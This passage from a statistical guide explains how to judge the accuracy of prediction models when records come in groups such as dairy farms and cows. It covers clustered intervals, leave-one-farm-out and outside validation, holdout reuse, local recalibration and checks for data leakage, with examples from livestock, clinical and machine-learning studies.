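At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points with 1,200 independent records and 6.4 points with 39. The usual interval is therefore too narrow by a factor of 5.5, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true accuracy only about 28% of the time.

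Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a milder version of this problem for text classifiers, where one person writes many texts just as one farm supplies many records. With about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people and a within-person correlation of about 0.1, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value about 65% of the time instead of 95%.

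More records from the same farms hardly help. Even with unlimited records per farm, 12 farms would give only as much information as 12/0.3 = 40 independent records. The same 1,200 records spread over 24 farms would give as much as about 76. Anglin makes the same point with a total of 400 texts and an accuracy of 90%. The interval extends 4.3 points either side with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50.

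When there are few groups, the margin of error needs a second correction, because the estimated spread between groups is uncertain. The analyst should replace 1.96 with the multiplier from the t distribution, using one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. For 12 farms, this multiplier is 2.20. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, correcting only the number of records gave 93.0% coverage, and also correcting the degrees of freedom gave 94.7%.

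Which groups to count depends on the target setting, as does the number of folds. If the model will be used only on the current 12 farms, the cows are the independent units. With four records per cow and a within-cow correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the dataset gives about as much information as 630 independent records.

Some measures also use only part of the data. Recall, the share of sick cows that the model detects, depends only on the sick cows. Suppose the model detects 27 of 30 sick cows, each cow has one record, and farms make no difference. The usual formula gives an interval from 79% to 101%, but recall can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data, runs from 74% to 97%. Anglin found that with 20 cases and a true recall of 95%, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 66% of the time, while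 the Wilson interval and similar methods came close to 95%.

### The average farm and the next farm

A buyer cannot use an interval for the average score to predict a model's accuracy on one farm. For example, when van Breukelen and colleagues tested predictions of GreenFeed methane measurements on farms left out of training, the accuracy across 12 farms, measured as a correlation, was 0.31 ± 0.20.

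The first step is to check what the ± means. The figure is labelled "Mean ± SD", but the whole process was repeated 15 times, so the standard deviation could in principle describe the repeats. The worst and best farms scored −0.16 and 0.59, and the mean was 0.31, so the standard deviation across the 12 farms must be at least 0.17, whatever the other ten scored. A spread of 0.20 across farms is therefore consistent with the results.

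If m is the number of farms, s the standard deviation of their scores and t the multiplier, the 95% interval for the average over all such farms is

$$\bar{r} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} = 0.31 \pm 2.20 \times \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{12}}$$

or about 0.18 to 0.44. The range to expect for the score on one new farm is

$$\bar{r} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}} = 0.31 \pm 2.20 \times 0.20 \times \sqrt{1+\frac{1}{12}}$$

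or about −0.15 to 0.77. The model almost certainly has some skill on average, but on a given farm it might be useless or quite good.

With more farms, the interval for the average keeps shrinking, but the range for one new farm does not. The sniffer results, at 0.13 ± 0.15, came from 46 farms. The interval for their average is 0.09 to 0.17, while the range for one new farm is −0.18 to 0.44. Data from more farms could improve the model or make it more consistent, but they can't remove real differences between farms.

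These figures are approximate for two reasons. First, the 12 scores are not independent, because any two models share 10 of their 11 training farms. This mainly affects the interval for the average. Second, the formulas assume that scores follow a normal distribution, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Using Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1, changes the range for a new farm to about −0.18 to 0.68.

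Part of the spread is also noise from the limited number of cows. With an average of 66 cows per farm, chance would give each farm's correlation a standard error of about 0.11, which accounts for roughly 30% of the variance between scores. Removing this noise would narrow the range for a new farm's underlying accuracy to about −0.08 to 0.70. Both calculations treat the 12 farms as a random sample of the farms that will use the model, but farms that agree to host methane equipment may be unusual.

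A simpler range, from the lowest to the highest score already seen, does not assume a normal distribution. If the new farm comes from the same population as the other m, its score has a (m − 1)/(m + 1) chance of falling in this range. For 12 farms that is 11/13, or 85%, so −0.16 to 0.59 is an 85% range for the next farm. For the 46 sniffer farms, the observed range of −0.30 to 0.39 is a 96% range. Reaching 95% with this method takes at least 39 farms.

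### Choosing an interval with 12 farms

The t interval calculated above from the farm scores is the simplest sound way to put a margin of error on the average score. It doesn't need an estimate of ρ, because the spread of the farm scores already includes the effect of grouping.

Alternatively, the analyst can resample whole farms, which is called the cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws 12 farms at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and averages their scores. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. This is useful for measures such as F1 that have no simple formula for the margin of error. However, the interval is too narrow when there are few groups. With 12 farms, it is about 15% narrower than the t interval. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, its coverage was below 90% with fewer than 20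 people.

Anglin suggests two changes. The first is to add one invented person with one correct and one incorrect text, which stops the interval from collapsing when nearly every answer is right. The second is to resample the texts within each chosen person as well. With 20 people, coverage was 91.7% with the first change alone and 94.7% with both. With only about three texts per person, the second change made the intervals wider than necessary.

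These bootstraps reuse the held-out predictions without refitting the model, so they don't account for the shared training data. If the analyst refits the model on each resample, all copies of a farm must stay on the same side of every split. Otherwise the model will be tested on farms it trained on.

The corrected resampled t, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003, allows for shared training data with a rule of thumb. For J splits, it replaces the usual variance of the average, s²/J, with

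$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

In leave-one-farm-out with 12 equal farms, J is 12 and the ratio of test to training data is 1/11, so the interval is 45% wider. Nadeau and Bengio derived the rule for repeated random splits, and it can be too cautious here. For the earlier model that predicts each farm's value from the average of the other 11, the true standard deviation of the score is 0.465 and the usual formula gives about 0.44, which is only 5% too low. The gap could be much larger for a flexible model with many features, as in the opening example with 90 records.

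| Method | 95% interval for average GreenFeed accuracy | Main weakness with 12 farms |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 1,541 records as independent | 0.26 to 0.36 | Ignores differences between farms |
| Resample whole farms | About 0.20 to 0.42 | Too narrow with few farms |
| t interval on the farm scores | 0.18 to 0.44 | Ignores shared training farms |
| Corrected t | 0.13 to 0.49 | May be too wide for simple models |

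For the dairy data, the t interval is reasonable for a simple model and the corrected t is safer for a flexible one. The analyst should also list all 12 farm scores with the number of cows on each farm, so that a reader can calculate any of these intervals and see whether one farm is responsible for most of the spread. If a farm has only 25 cows, its score is too noisy to support conclusions about that farm.

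### What repeating the folds can reduce

Repeating cross-validation with new random folds reduces only the noise from how the data were split, which O'Connell and Speiser call split noise. It does not reduce the uncertainty from having sampled these particular farms. Leave-one-farm-out has no split noise, so repeating it can only average out randomness in the model fitting, such as the random choices in a random forest.

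A common mistake is to count every repeat as new evidence. Fifteen repeats on the 12 GreenFeed farms give 180 scores. Dividing the standard deviation of 0.20 by √180 would produce an interval of 0.28 to 0.34, and with enough repeats the interval would shrink toward zero. The analyst should instead average each farm's scores over the repeats and then calculate the interval from the 12 averages. The corrected t limits this error because its second term doesn't shrink as J increases.

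### Comparing two models on the same farms

The error intervals of two models can overlap widely even when one model is reliably better. A farm that is hard to predict for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the uncertainty cancels when the analyst compares the models farm by farm. Both models should use the same splits, and the analyst should calculate the difference in error on each farm and then an interval for the average difference.

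Suppose models A and B have average squared errors of 7.0 and 6.4 over the 12 farms. Each model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 between farms, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a 95% interval of −1.1 to 2.3 for the difference of 0.6. The standard deviation of the farm-by-farm differences is √(2 × 2² × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.89, so the paired interval is much narrower, at 0.03 to 1.17.

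That interval barely excludes zero, and it doesn't account for the shared training farms. The corrected t widens it to −0.22 to 1.42. The evidence for model B is therefore weak, and model A would be a sensible choice if it is cheaper or simpler.

Counting wins is a useful check because one extreme farm can't dominate it. If the models were equally good and the farms independent, one or the other would win on at least 10 of the 12 farms about 4% of the time, and on at least 9 about 15% of the time. Model B would need to win on at least 10 farms for the count alone to be convincing. If the analyst tuned either model, the comparison should use scores from an outer cross-validation loop, computed on data that wasn't used for tuning. Otherwise the model with more settings has an unfair advantage.

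## Testing on farms, years and populations outside the study

Every score described so far comes from data the analyst already had. An outside test scores a finished model on data gathered separately, at other farms, in other years or in another population. Few models are tested this way. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two earlier reviews of prediction models in psychiatry, in which 20.0% and 29.9% of the studies had tested their models on outside data.

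### When to lock some of the data away

The nearest substitute within one dataset is a locked holdout, a set of records that nobody uses until the model is final. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against it for most datasets. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 from 20,207 trauma patients, fitted a model to 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest. In small samples the test AUC varied widely and averaged below the 0.815 that the model reached with all the data. In very large samples the model hardly overfitted, so the holdout gave almost no information beyond the training score.

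Reserving 2 of the 12 dairy farms for a final test would leave 10 for everything else, and the test would be imprecise. In the Dutch GreenFeed study, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.20 between farms, so an average over two farms would have a standard error of about 0.14, compared with 0.06 over all 12.

Collins and colleagues accept a single split when the model takes too long to fit repeatedly, or when data-sharing rules keep two datasets apart, provided both parts are very large. A locked holdout also makes sense when many people will try models on the same data and nobody can repeat all their choices inside nested cross-validation. Someone other than the analysts should hold the outcomes until the final test. With 12 farms, it is usually better to use them all for cross-validation and use new data for the locked test. Next season's records can be used for this if the analyst finishes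 the model before they arrive.

### Rotating whole sites and fitting the final model on all of them

Medical researchers use a procedure like leave-one-farm-out, called internal-external cross-validation, that leaves out hospitals, regions or studies instead of farms. The analyst repeats every model-building step in each round, then checks how much the scores differ between sites, often using a meta-analysis to separate real differences from chance. *Developing clinical prediction models* recommends building the final model by repeating the same steps on data from all the sites.

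For example, one model predicts which patients in hospital with covid-19 will get worse. Its developers used data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. When they left out each region in turn and tested the model on it, the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This is strong evidence that the model transferred between UK regions at that stage of the pandemic. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, still call for a new test because vaccines have since changed the patient population.

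The rotation can't fully replace an outside test. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* points out that it gives no guarantee for kinds of site missing from the data. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* prefers rotation to a test on one outside study, because that study may be unusual, but notes that the model's developers normally do the rotation themselves, so it is not an independent check.

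An analyst may also want to drop a site where the model scores poorly. *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* allows this when the site represents a population the model doesn't suit. The analyst should then be able to describe that population in advance, for example as farms that graze their cows all year. Dropping farm 7 only because the model failed there raises the average score but doesn't help the next buyer, who can't tell whether their farm is like farm 7.

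### Planning an outside test

An outside test on new dairy farms could go as follows:

1. Freeze the model. Save the coefficients, the preparation steps and any threshold, and change none of them during the test. Scaling the new records by their own averages would already make it a different model.
2. Write down the main measure and the pass mark before anyone sees the outcomes. For example, the model might have to beat the development average as a prediction on at least nine of ten farms.
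3. Choose farms and years that differ from the development data in known ways, and record the breed, ration, laboratory and instrument.
4. Decide how many farms to recruit, and then how many cows on each.
5. Score ranking and calibration separately, on each farm and overall.

Step 3 determines what the analyst can learn from a failure. If both the farm and the year are new, the analyst can't tell which change caused a poor score. Also testing the model on some of the original farms in the new year helps separate the two.

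*Comparison of Single-Breed and Multi-Breed Training Populations for Infrared Predictions* mainly tested prediction across breeds. When predicting blood ketones in Holsteins, models trained on other Holsteins had a correlation of 0.81, and models trained on Brown Swiss cows had a correlation 7% lower. At least 25 of the 41 herds supplied both breeds, so this result gives little evidence of how well the models would work for Holsteins on new farms.

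#### How many farms and how many cows

Riley and colleagues calculate how many people a test needs from the precision the analyst wants. Their example is a model that predicts pain on a scale from 0 to 100. A test on 53 people gave an R² of 0.40 with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.60. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.1 would take 886 people.

These calculations treat people as independent, but cows on the same farm are not independent. In the earlier four-part example, the farm effect had a variance of 3, and the animal effect and noise together had a variance of 4. With m new farms, B cows per farm and one record per cow, the standard error of the model's average error is √(3/m + 4/(mB)). The table shows four ways to divide 250 blood tests among farms.

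| Farms | Cows per farm | Standard error of the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.28 |

Treating the 250 cows as independent would give 0.17, which is too small for every row. More farms are always better for this measure, but five cows per farm are too few to judge how well the model ranks cows within a farm. About 25 cows per farm, on as many farms as the budget allows, is a reasonable compromise.

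If the model passes on all 10 test farms, the analyst can be 95% confident only that it would pass on at least 74% of similar farms. Raising the 74% to 90% at the same confidence level takes 29 test farms with no failures.

#### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a model predicts ketone concentrations of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for four cows on a new farm, and the measured values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The model ranks the cows correctly but underestimates the first three concentrations.

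The mean error is the average prediction minus the average measurement. Here it is 0.90 − 1.05 = −0.15, so the model predicts too low on average. The calibration slope is the slope of a line fitted to the measurements against the predictions. Here it is 0.5, because a difference of 0.2 between two predictions corresponds to a real difference of only 0.1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, which is typical of overfitting.

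For yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst estimates the slope on the log-odds scale. Estimating it precisely takes more data than measuring how well the model ranks cases. For the covid-19 model, Riley and colleagues calculate that a precise slope needs 949 patients, compared with 347 for a precise AUC. They also simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. A calibration plot from one small farm can therefore look poor by chance, even if the model is well calibrated.

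### Outside tests of livestock models

#### Methane on Irish farms

*Validation of a previously developed enteric methane emission prediction model* (Frizzarin, Lahart and Berry, 2024) tested an Irish equation that predicts methane from milk spectra, milk yield and days since calving. Its developers had fitted it to data on 277 grazing cows from 2020 to 2022. The test used 1,715 records from 157 other cows in 2023, most of them from a farm that was not in the development data.

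The correlation between predicted and measured methane was 0.38, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 in cross-validation and 0.55 to 0.71 when the developers held out whole experimental treatments. The average correlation on new farms in the Dutch GreenFeed study was similar, at 0.31. The 0.38 may be lower than the earlier results partly because methane varied less among the 2023 cows, with a standard deviation of 56 grams a day, compared with 94 in the development data.

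The root mean squared error was 80 grams a day, worse than predicting the 2023 average for every cow. Judging by the published averages, much of this error seems to have been a constant offset. For the cows at the two extremes, the predictions averaged about 60 grams more than the measurements. Removing an offset of that size would lower the error to about 53 grams, only slightly better than predicting the average.

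Frizzarin and colleagues conclude that the equation can still identify groups of high and low emitters. The 10% of cows that they describe as having the highest predictions emitted 417 grams a day on average, and the 10% with the lowest emitted 221. A correlation of 0.38 would give a gap of about 74 grams, but the reported gap is nearly 200. That is almost exactly what sorting the cows by measured methane would give, so the evidence for the conclusion is weak. They call the accuracy relatively poor in the abstract but call the accuracy measures acceptable in the discussion. A minimum accuracy set before the test would have settled whether the result was acceptable.

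#### Cattle behaviour across datasets

*Advancing standardized cattle behavior classification with a random forest model* (2026) covers five sets of motion-sensor data from different cattle. Accuracy was between 86% and 97% when each dataset was split at random. For six Japanese beef cattle, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 61.5% when the researchers held out one animal at a time.

The researchers then trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another, for all 12 pairings of four datasets. Accuracy averaged 38% and ranged from 3% to 95%. Training on a grazing herd and testing on the Japanese cattle gave 95.3%, while the reverse gave 47.5%. The fifth dataset came from two cows and was used only to compare different sensor signals from the same animals, so it did not provide an outside test.

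Even the 95.3% accuracy may not show that the model transferred, because a model that predicted the same behaviour for every record could have produced the published results. If that behaviour made up 95.3% of the test records, its F1 would be 0.976. The weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the behaviours according to how common they are, would then be 0.953 × 0.976 = 0.930, the same as the published figure.

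The low scores are also hard to interpret because the tests changed the measurements and labels along with the cattle. The sensors were on the neck, ear or nose, and the datasets used different names for behaviours. Each window held 15 readings, which covered 0.6 seconds in one dataset and 15 seconds in another. The tests therefore can't show how a model would do on new cattle wearing the same sensor.

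#### Milk spectra on another instrument

Differences between instruments are easier to correct. *Daily standardization of milk mid-infrared spectra in a comprehensive regression model framework* (Mensching, Braunleder and colleagues, 2024) used 2.3 million routine spectra from five spectrometers in Germany. For each instrument, day and wavelength, the researchers estimated how far the readings deviated from the values expected from the milk's composition and the cow's stage of lactation, and removed the deviation.

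One study tested a correction on models for milk fat, leaving out one of three instruments at a time. The correction reduced the error on the instrument left out from 0.110 to 0.032 percentage points of fat. On samples of standard milk with known fat content, which were not used to fit the model or the correction, the error fell from 0.038 to 0.019. This was close to the 0.014 of the laboratory's own routine, which uses those samples to correct its results.

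Fat is one of the easiest things to predict from a milk spectrum, and all five instruments came from one manufacturer, so the gain for ketones on another laboratory's equipment may differ. Correcting the spectra also doesn't account for differences in diet and breed. If a company uses such a correction, it should be part of the frozen model, and the outside test should apply it as the company would for a customer.

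### Antipsychotic trials and the attempts to repeat them

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a well-known recent failure to generalize in medicine. The team used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients, to predict from 217 measurements whether a patient's schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, for which 0.50 is chance.

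| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the results may depend too much on each trial's patients and procedures. They also chose among 400 penalty settings using the same folds that produced the 0.60, which may explain some of the fall to 0.54.

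Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, blame the number of predictors. They gathered 18 trials, including the original five, and used only 33 predictors. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 with 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. On three further trials kept out of training and tuning, it was 0.68. When they added 184 columns of random numbers to the 33 predictors, the accuracy of the original type of model fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Their training and test patients came from the same mix of trials, so differences between trials can't explain that fall.

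This is good evidence that the model was too complex for its data, although the new trials tested the same drug family and came from the same data provider. A model could fail on new farms for the same reason, so the analyst should check whether a smaller model does better before concluding that the farms are too different from those in the study.

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and on 323 in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. The remission model trained on the established group scored 69.0% in cross-validation and 63.5% on the first-episode group. The one trained on the first-episode group scored 62.4% in cross-validation and 65.7% on the established group. The models predicting a 25% fall in symptoms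 did not transfer in either direction.

The first model could still distinguish patients who would reach remission from those who would stay ill, but its calibration got worse. The average gap between predicted and actual rates rose from 0.16 to 0.23, and the model overestimated the risk of staying ill. After three months, 30.5% of the first group were in remission, compared with 67.8% of the second, so a model trained on the first group was likely to be too pessimistic about the second. A ketosis model can make the same kind of error on a farm where the disease is much rarer or more common than in the training data.

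### How a holdout wears out

A locked test set gives a fair score the first time it is used. With each later use, the analyst learns something about those particular records and can unintentionally carry that knowledge into the next model.

Suppose the holdout has 100 records, and an analyst has 101 rules that guess at random whether a cow is sick. The analyst scores each rule on the holdout, reverses every rule that scores below 50%, and takes the majority vote of all 101. By chance alone, each rule is then right on about 54% of the holdout records, and the majority vote is right on about 79%. On new cows, the vote is still right only half the time. Keeping only the best of the 101 rules would have given a holdout accuracy of about 63%, so combining many rules based on their holdout scores can overstate accuracy more than picking the best one.

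*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a program called Thresholdout, which analysts use to test models instead of accessing the holdout directly. The program calculates a model's accuracy on both the training data and the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training accuracy, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out.

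A larger holdout gives stronger protection. The most the answers can reveal about any one record is limited by 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ the noise level and n the number of holdout records, so this value should be small. With a budget of 10 and a noise level of 0.02, it is 0.1 for 10,000 records but 4.2 for 240, which is almost no protection. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that the number of false leads the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. A holdout of 200 records from two dairy farms has an effective size much smaller than 200.

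Large holdouts can remain useful after heavy reuse. For years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. In 2019 a team led by Benjamin Recht gathered new photographs in nearly the same way, and accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. Models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, so the team attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than overuse of the old set. A 2020 reanalysis led by Logan Engstrom traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the team had selected the new images, and left about 3.6 points unexplained.

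Livestock researchers with only a few test farms can't count on those farms remaining a fair test after using them to choose a model. The Australian herd in the body weight study stopped being a fair test for this reason. Researchers can guard against this by logging every use of a test set, reporting the first score, and recruiting new farms once the results have influenced the model.

### Correcting the model with a few records from the new farm

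Many calibration failures are easy to repair. A vet can take blood from a few cows on the new farm, and the analyst can then subtract the model's average error on those cows from later predictions. *Protocol for the development and validation of a Polypharmacy Assessment Score* includes a plan for local calibration even after internal-external cross-validation across medical practices.

In the four-part example, the uncorrected model has a mean squared error of 7 on a new farm, of which 3 comes from the farm effect. If the vet tests n cows once each, their average error equals the farm effect plus chance variation with a variance of 4/n. Subtracting this whole average leaves a mean squared error of 4 + 4/n for the other cows. Because part of the average is chance, subtracting only the fraction 3n/(3n + 4) of it reduces the error further, to 4 + 12/(3n + 4).

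| Cows tested on the new farm | Error after full correction | Error after partial correction | R² after partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 5.71 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 5.20 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 4.80 | 4.63 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 4.40 | 4.35 | 0.56 |

Five blood tests achieve most of the possible gain, which would raise R² to 0.60 at most. They are too few to correct the slope, because its standard error would be about 0.5 with five cows and still 0.23 with 25. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the cows, so it can't fix a poor ranking.

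The model's seller can claim an R² of 0.30 for a farm that has never tested its cows' blood and, with the correction, 0.54 for a farm that has just tested five cows. To estimate the second figure in leave-one-farm-out, the analyst draws five cows from the farm left out, corrects the model with them, scores it on the other 20, and repeats this with new draws. Including the five cows in the score would overstate the model's accuracy. The same applies to an outside test, and its plan should fix the number of local tests in advance.

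A correction also becomes less accurate over time. If 1 unit of the farm effect's variance of 3 is specific to a single season, even a perfect correction from this season leaves an error of 6 next season, an R² of 0.40. The claim should therefore include how often the farm has to repeat its blood tests.

Finally, a corrected model has to beat a stronger baseline than before, because the farm could use the average of its own few tests as the prediction for every cow. In the example, this average has an error of 8.4 with five cows, so the model's error of 4.63 is a clear improvement. The Irish methane equation would barely pass the same comparison. Without its offset, its error would be about 53 grams a day, compared with 56 for always predicting the 2023 average.

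## Checking a reported score

Readers of a published result can seldom test the model on new farms, but they can often tell from the paper alone what the score measures. If the data are public, they can also run a few quick tests to see how much of the score comes from recognizing farms or animals.

### Four questions to ask about a paper

The reader should first find out what the researchers held out. The term "ten-fold cross-validation" doesn't specify this, as Baygin and colleagues point out, because a fold could hold records, cows or farms. Sometimes the record counts rule out one of these. For example, if every cow has four records and a test fold has 150, the folds can't consist of whole cows, because 150 isn't a multiple of four. If the held-out unit remains unclear, the reader should treat the split as unknown. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of datasets for classifying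 time series, labels a split "leaking" if there is evidence that both sides contain series from the same subject, device or recording session. It labels a split "clean" if the documentation rules this out or if the series are separate events with no known grouping, and "unknown" otherwise.

The next thing to check is the number of independent groups, overall and in the rarer class. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, reanalysed a public set of 195 voice recordings used to detect Parkinson's disease. The recordings come from 32 people, only eight of them healthy.

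The reader should then list every decision that the researchers made using the test records, such as which features, settings or threshold to use. Decisions that used the outcomes matter most. In a second dataset, with 59 people and 22,277 measures of gene activity, Datta and Miranda Soberanis picked the 50 measures that differed most between patients and healthy people. The AUC was 0.998 when they used everyone's data to pick the measures and 0.711 when they used only the training folds. Picking the 50 most variable measures, which ignores the diagnoses, gave about 0.5 either way.

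Finally, the claim should cover only populations and environments like those in the test data. *Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models* (Wilson, Schoeman and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recognized the behaviour of captive foxes with 95.5% accuracy but classified everything as grooming when applied to wild foxes. The captive score may have been correct, but it could not support a claim about wild foxes.

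Checking a reported score sometimes requires reading the code as well as the paper. In a study of civil war prediction, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found leakage in four papers by examining the code, and noted that nobody could have caught the errors from the text.

### Predicting the farm or animal from the features

If the data are available, the analyst can train a classifier to predict the source of each record. For the dairy data, it would predict the farm from the milk measurements, with each cow's records in one fold so that recognizing a cow doesn't help. Guessing would be right one time in 12. If the classifier does much better than that, a ketone model could also tell the farms apart.

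Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, ran this test on brain recordings from 63 people, 33 of them with depression. A classifier identified the person from a two-second segment with 94% balanced accuracy. They then looked up the diagnosis of each person it named, which gave an AUC of 1.000 without any training on diagnoses. A model trained on diagnoses had an AUC of 0.9996 on a random split and 0.939 on new people. Identity alone could explain the random-split score, but the recordings also contained information about diagnosis that carried over to new people. The test shows that a model could use identity, but it doesn't establish that the model did so or that it learned nothing else.

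The test can also mislead when disease rates differ between farms, because a classifier might identify the farm by detecting the disease. The analyst can avoid this by predicting the farm among healthy cows only. Datta and Miranda Soberanis ran an equivalent check on their gene data, which came from participants recruited in two groups. Among the 40 patients alone, gene activity predicted the recruitment group with an AUC of 0.906, so diagnosis could not explain the difference between the groups. In a subset with equal numbers of patients and healthy people, the AUC for diagnosis was still 0.838, with an interval from 0.626 to 1.000.

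### Comparing the model with a group average

Under a random split, a simple baseline ignores the milk measurements and predicts each record with the average outcome of the training records from the same farm. In the four-part ketone example, the farm effect accounts for 3 of the 10 units of variance. If s(x) varies independently from record to record, this baseline has an R² of about 0.30. Predicting with the average of the cow's other three records does slightly better, at 0.33. A model with an R² of 0.35 on the same split may look respectable but improves little on these averages.

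A model that ties with the baseline can still be useful. A model that had learned only s(x) would also score 0.30, and it would keep that score on a new farm, where no farm average exists. The comparison should therefore also be made on a grouped split, with the average of the training farms as the baseline. Datta and Miranda Soberanis did this for a model that predicts the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from about 140 voice recordings for each of 42 patients. Its R² fell from 0.105 on a random split to −0.037 on new patients. Its average error on new patients was 9.1 points, compared with 8.9 for predicting the training average for everyone.

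### Shuffling the outcomes

Shuffling the outcomes breaks their link to the measurements while leaving the groups in place. The analyst keeps the random split, shuffles the outcomes, repeats every modelling step and checks how much of the score remains. The table shows the result for the four-part example, assuming that the model can identify every cow and farm from the milk. "Whole cows" means that a cow's four ketone values move together to another cow.

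| What the analyst shuffles | What the model can still use | R² under a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | milk signal, farm and cow | 0.75 |
| Whole cows within each farm | farm and cow | 0.41 |
| Whole cows across all farms | cow | 0.38 |
| Single records within each farm | farm | 0.30 |
| Single records across all farms | nothing | about 0 |

If the last kind of shuffle gives a score clearly above chance, the likely cause is a mistake in the procedure, such as selecting features before the split.

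*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) recommends that, when each subject has one diagnosis, testers shuffle the diagnoses between subjects and give all of a subject's records the same label. It compares the real score with the spread of scores from many shuffles. For the voice recordings from 22 men described earlier, the real AUC fell in the middle of that spread. For a screen-tapping test, also with 22 men, the real AUC fell in the tail, so that model had learned something about the disease as well as about the men.

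Shuffling data within groups tests whether a model's score reflects more than differences between the groups. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* does this with brain scans from several sites, shuffling the outcomes only within each site. Wang shuffled milk spectra within farms for the same purpose.

A model that beats the shuffled scores can still fail on a new farm, because the test only shows that it learned something besides identity. The drop in score doesn't estimate performance on a new farm. In the table, the score drops by 0.34, from 0.75 to 0.41, while the R² on a new farm is 0.30 at best. A score that remains after shuffling within farms may reflect a real effect, because a farm's ration can raise its cows' ketones.

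An analyst who has the predictions but can't refit the model can use the test in Spisak (2022), *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*. It checks whether the predictions still depend on a variable such as the farm after accounting for the true outcome.

### Rescoring with a grouped split

The most direct check is to refit the same model with whole groups held out. On the 195 voice recordings, Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that the AUC fell from 0.892 with random folds to 0.693 with whole people held out. Resampling the 32 people gave an interval of 0.087 to 0.330 for the drop. A single grouped split gave an AUC of 0.780 instead of 0.693, so rescoring a small dataset once gives only a rough estimate.

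They also found that shuffling the rows before using scikit-learn's GroupKFold doesn't change the folds, because the function assigns groups to folds by size. Ten "repeats" of the voice analysis therefore used the same folds. A paper whose grouped score never varies between repeats may contain this mistake.

A gap is also not entirely due to identity if the two fits differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, removed such differences in an audit of models that predict the flight of a 27-gram drone. The audit used 106 flight recordings, 26 of them as the test set. Two models each trained on 16,000 short samples of flight, 12,000 of which were the same for both. The remaining 4,000 came from the test recordings for one model and from other flights for the other. Both models used the same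 validation and test data.

Shulman decided in advance that a positive result required access to the test recordings to lower the error by at least 10%, with a 95% interval for the change that excluded zero. The error in the position predicted one second ahead fell 12.1%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.074 metres to a rise of 0.001, so the result was negative. An earlier, less controlled trial had shown a large gap between two models, but they had trained on different amounts of data, and the validation data could come from the test recordings.

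The negative result is weak evidence that sharing recordings is harmless. Five secondary comparisons, using other time horizons or another version of the model, all showed errors 10% to 18% lower with access, and their intervals excluded zero. These comparisons use the same 26 flights, so they are not independent confirmation. Differences between flights caused 96% of the uncertainty in the main result, and random seeds caused only 1%. A single flight accounts for about 40% of the average gap. Testing more flights would have reduced the uncertainty far more than retraining the models.

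### What the bioLeak package automates

*bioLeak*, a 2026 R package, runs several of these checks on a fitted model. It shuffles the outcomes, tests whether the folds line up with batches or studies, and searches for near-duplicate records and features that predict the outcome suspiciously well. It can also compare a careful analysis with a leaky one.

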